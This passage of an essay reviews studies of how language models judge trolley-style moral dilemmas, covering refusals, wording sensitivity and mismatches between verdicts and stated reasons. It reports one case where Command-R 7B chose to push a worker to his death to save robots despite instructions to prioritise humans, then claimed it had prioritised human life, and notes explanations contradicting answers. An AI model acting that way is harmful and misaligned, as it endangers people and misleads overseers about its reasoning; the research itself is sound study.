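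Singh and colleagues think safety training is responsible. Developers train models to avoid producing text that resembles harm, and describing oneself pushing a man to his death resembles harm more than describing oneself pulling a lever. If so, the models would appear to follow a moral principle because they avoid text that resembles harm.

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, is another possible cause. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, as evidence that models have a strong omission bias and that fine-tuning them as chatbots can produce it. A model with this bias would tend not to push the man off the footbridge, whether his death was a means or a side effect. But it would also tend not to pull the lever, and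 these ten models pulled it. Omission bias may contribute to the result in Footbridge but cannot by itself explain the difference between the two cases.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues counted them as decisions to do nothing, which mattered most for GPT-OSS 20B, which refused 19% of all prompts. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, argues that refusals are not moral verdicts. He tested four older OpenAI models in March 2026, after other researchers had reported that a model trained to reason before answering was more willing to sacrifice one person for five.

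Those researchers had used a very short prompt: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich compared it with three other wordings and collected 100 answers to each wording from every model. The table gives the percentage of answers that endorsed sacrificing the one person, for the original wording and for one that described the situation in full.

| | Switch, original | Switch, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
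|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

With the original wording, 69% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, which makes it appear to oppose pulling the lever. When the prompt described the case, it almost always approved. Similarly, o3-mini refused to answer the original question about Footbridge in 86% of its replies, but when the prompt described the case, it never refused and usually endorsed the push.

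GPT-4o-mini never endorsed the push when the prompt described the case and asked whether the user should do it, but when asked whether the push was morally permissible, it said yes in 92% of its answers. This change might not reflect a distinction between what one may do and what one should do, because the same model kept answering "yes" in Switch even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

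GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of its answers on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although the model version and prompt were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the filters or other software around the model. Of the four models, only GPT-4o answered Footbridge consistently, never endorsing the push in any of the four wordings.

### Familiar stories and small changes

Another disadvantage of trolley cases is that models' training text probably contains both the stories and the usual verdicts, since philosophers and journalists have discussed them for decades. The short prompt in Himmelreich's experiment relies on the model already knowing the trolley problem, because it doesn't explain it. A model could repeat the popular answers to Switch and Footbridge without applying any principle that would extend to a new case.

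In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 descriptions of behaviour from earlier psychology experiments and changed a few words in each to give it a new meaning. They then asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to +4. For the original descriptions, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 or higher.

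One rewording changed only the agent's purpose. In the original, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and in the new version the purpose is to shave him. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 descriptions, the new wording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average. The average change was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70b and 1.25 for CENTAUR, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments.

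This is a serious problem for tests of double effect, because the best pairs of stories, such as Loop and Man-in-Front, also differ by only a few words. A model that misses a change from "shame" to "shave" could easily miss those differences too. But the four models are not recent, and newer ones may detect small changes more reliably.

Some newer models seem less sensitive to rewording that doesn't change the meaning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios. But ten pairs are too few to estimate how often such rewording would change a verdict, and the experiment did not test whether the models respond when a small change in wording alters the meaning.

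Even a model that reads a dilemma carefully may weigh its details differently than people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and only killing its leader will save them. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family.

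Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. On average, the models' choices shifted most when the story stated the consequences explicitly. That change had the least effect on a group of 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas, shifting their judgements by 8 points. Their judgements shifted most, by 12 points, when the victims were family or friends.

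Models that agreed more with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react more like them when the dilemmas were changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's verdicts on only 35% of the original dilemmas, while GPT-4o-mini matched 65%, but OpenHermes's reactions to added emotion were closer to people's. Killing the gang leader has the same role in the plan whether the hostages are strangers or relatives, so the means principle does not explain why the verdicts changed.

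Even morally irrelevant features can affect models' judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that unpleasant details of this kind make models more disapproving of other people's behaviour. According to *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding positive emotions makes models more approving and negative ones less so, while human annotators show no such systematic shift.

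### Answers and explanations

Models usually explain their verdicts fluently, unlike most people in the Harvard survey, but Madur's main experiment gives some reason for caution about inferring their principles from these explanations. It compared each of the five models' answers to 100 scenarios with reasoning mode off and on. The models gave a verdict and chose the ethical theory behind it from a list that included utilitarianism and deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

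| | Verdict changed | Theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

In all five models, turning on reasoning changed the choice of theory more often than the verdict. This suggests that the chosen theory often does not produce the verdict. The evidence is only moderate, because rival theories agree about many ordinary cases, and all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios with reasoning off. The list of theories did not include double effect, so a model whose answers followed it would have had to choose "deontological" or "other". The scenarios include Footbridge, Loop and a case about double effect, but the percentages combine them with questions about fairness, loyalty and public policy.

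In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley problems, many of them deliberately absurd, to 14 models, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. When given no moral theory to follow, the models pulled the lever in 66% of cases on average. This rose to 82% when they were told to follow utilitarianism, but fell only to 63% when they were told to follow deontology.

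That small fall is not necessarily a mistake, because a deontologist who accepts double effect may divert the trolley in Switch, and most of the 27 problems also involve a lever and a side track. But under deontology the models' explanations contradicted their answers in 14% of cases, compared with 8% without a theory. In some of these cases, the model answered that it would pull the lever but explained that one must never harm innocent people. The explanation did not reveal the principle behind the answer in those cases, and it may not have done so in others where the two agreed. The paper's comparisons with public opinion need more caution, because it lists 38% of voters as willing to sacrifice themselves for five people but elsewhere gives public support for self-sacrifice as 82%.

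A model's explanation can also cite a rule that its choice breaks. Singh and colleagues gave Command-R 7B a story in which a fire threatens four prototype robots, and instructed it to put human safety above that of robots. The model chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save the robots. Its explanation was that the robots could help in future rescues, and it included the sentence "This action prioritises human life over robot destruction."

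### What a better test would vary

Testing whether a model follows the means principle requires cases in which that principle and its rivals predict different answers. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses this approach for a related question, whether models follow rules or just avoid harm. In most test scenarios, the option that follows the rule is also the less harmful one, so the paper adds 264 scenarios in which obeying a written approval procedure lets an absent third party suffer a loss that openly departing from the procedure would prevent.

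A similar set for double effect could avoid trolleys. Suppose gas is leaking into a room with five workers. A controller can redirect it into a room with one worker, where a safety device will shut off the supply a few minutes later, too late to save him. In one version, the device reacts to the gas. In the other, it reacts only when someone in the room stops moving. The controller presses the same button in both versions, touches nobody, and causes the same death. But in the second version, his plan works only if the worker collapses.

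Researchers could then vary one other feature at a time. They could have the controller push the worker into the room by hand, or do nothing and let the gas reach him. They would need several wordings of each version, none using the phrase "as a means", and some pairs in which a single word changed the role of the harm. People should judge the same stories and check that they contain the intended contrast, which GPT-4 had difficulty writing. It would be sensible to count refusals separately and to repeat the test on different days.

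The model should answer factual questions as well as moral ones, such as whether the controller's plan would still work if the worker were wearing a gas mask. It would if the device reacts to gas, but not if it waits for him to stop moving. In a harmless version, the device could wait for a potted plant to wilt. This would show whether the model rates the useful effect as more intended even when there is nothing to disapprove of, as people did in Cushman and Young's stories about rocks.

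Such a test could distinguish several kinds of model that now look alike. If a model answers the question about the mask correctly but judges both versions equally permissible, it can tell a means from a side effect but does not treat the difference as morally important. A model that condemns only the version with a push is responding to contact or force. If a model judges the two versions differently but gets the question about the mask wrong, the wording has probably influenced its judgement. The best evidence for the means principle would come from a model that answers the factual questions correctly, judges the second version more harshly in every wording, and changes its verdict when a new detail makes the worker's collapse unnecessary.
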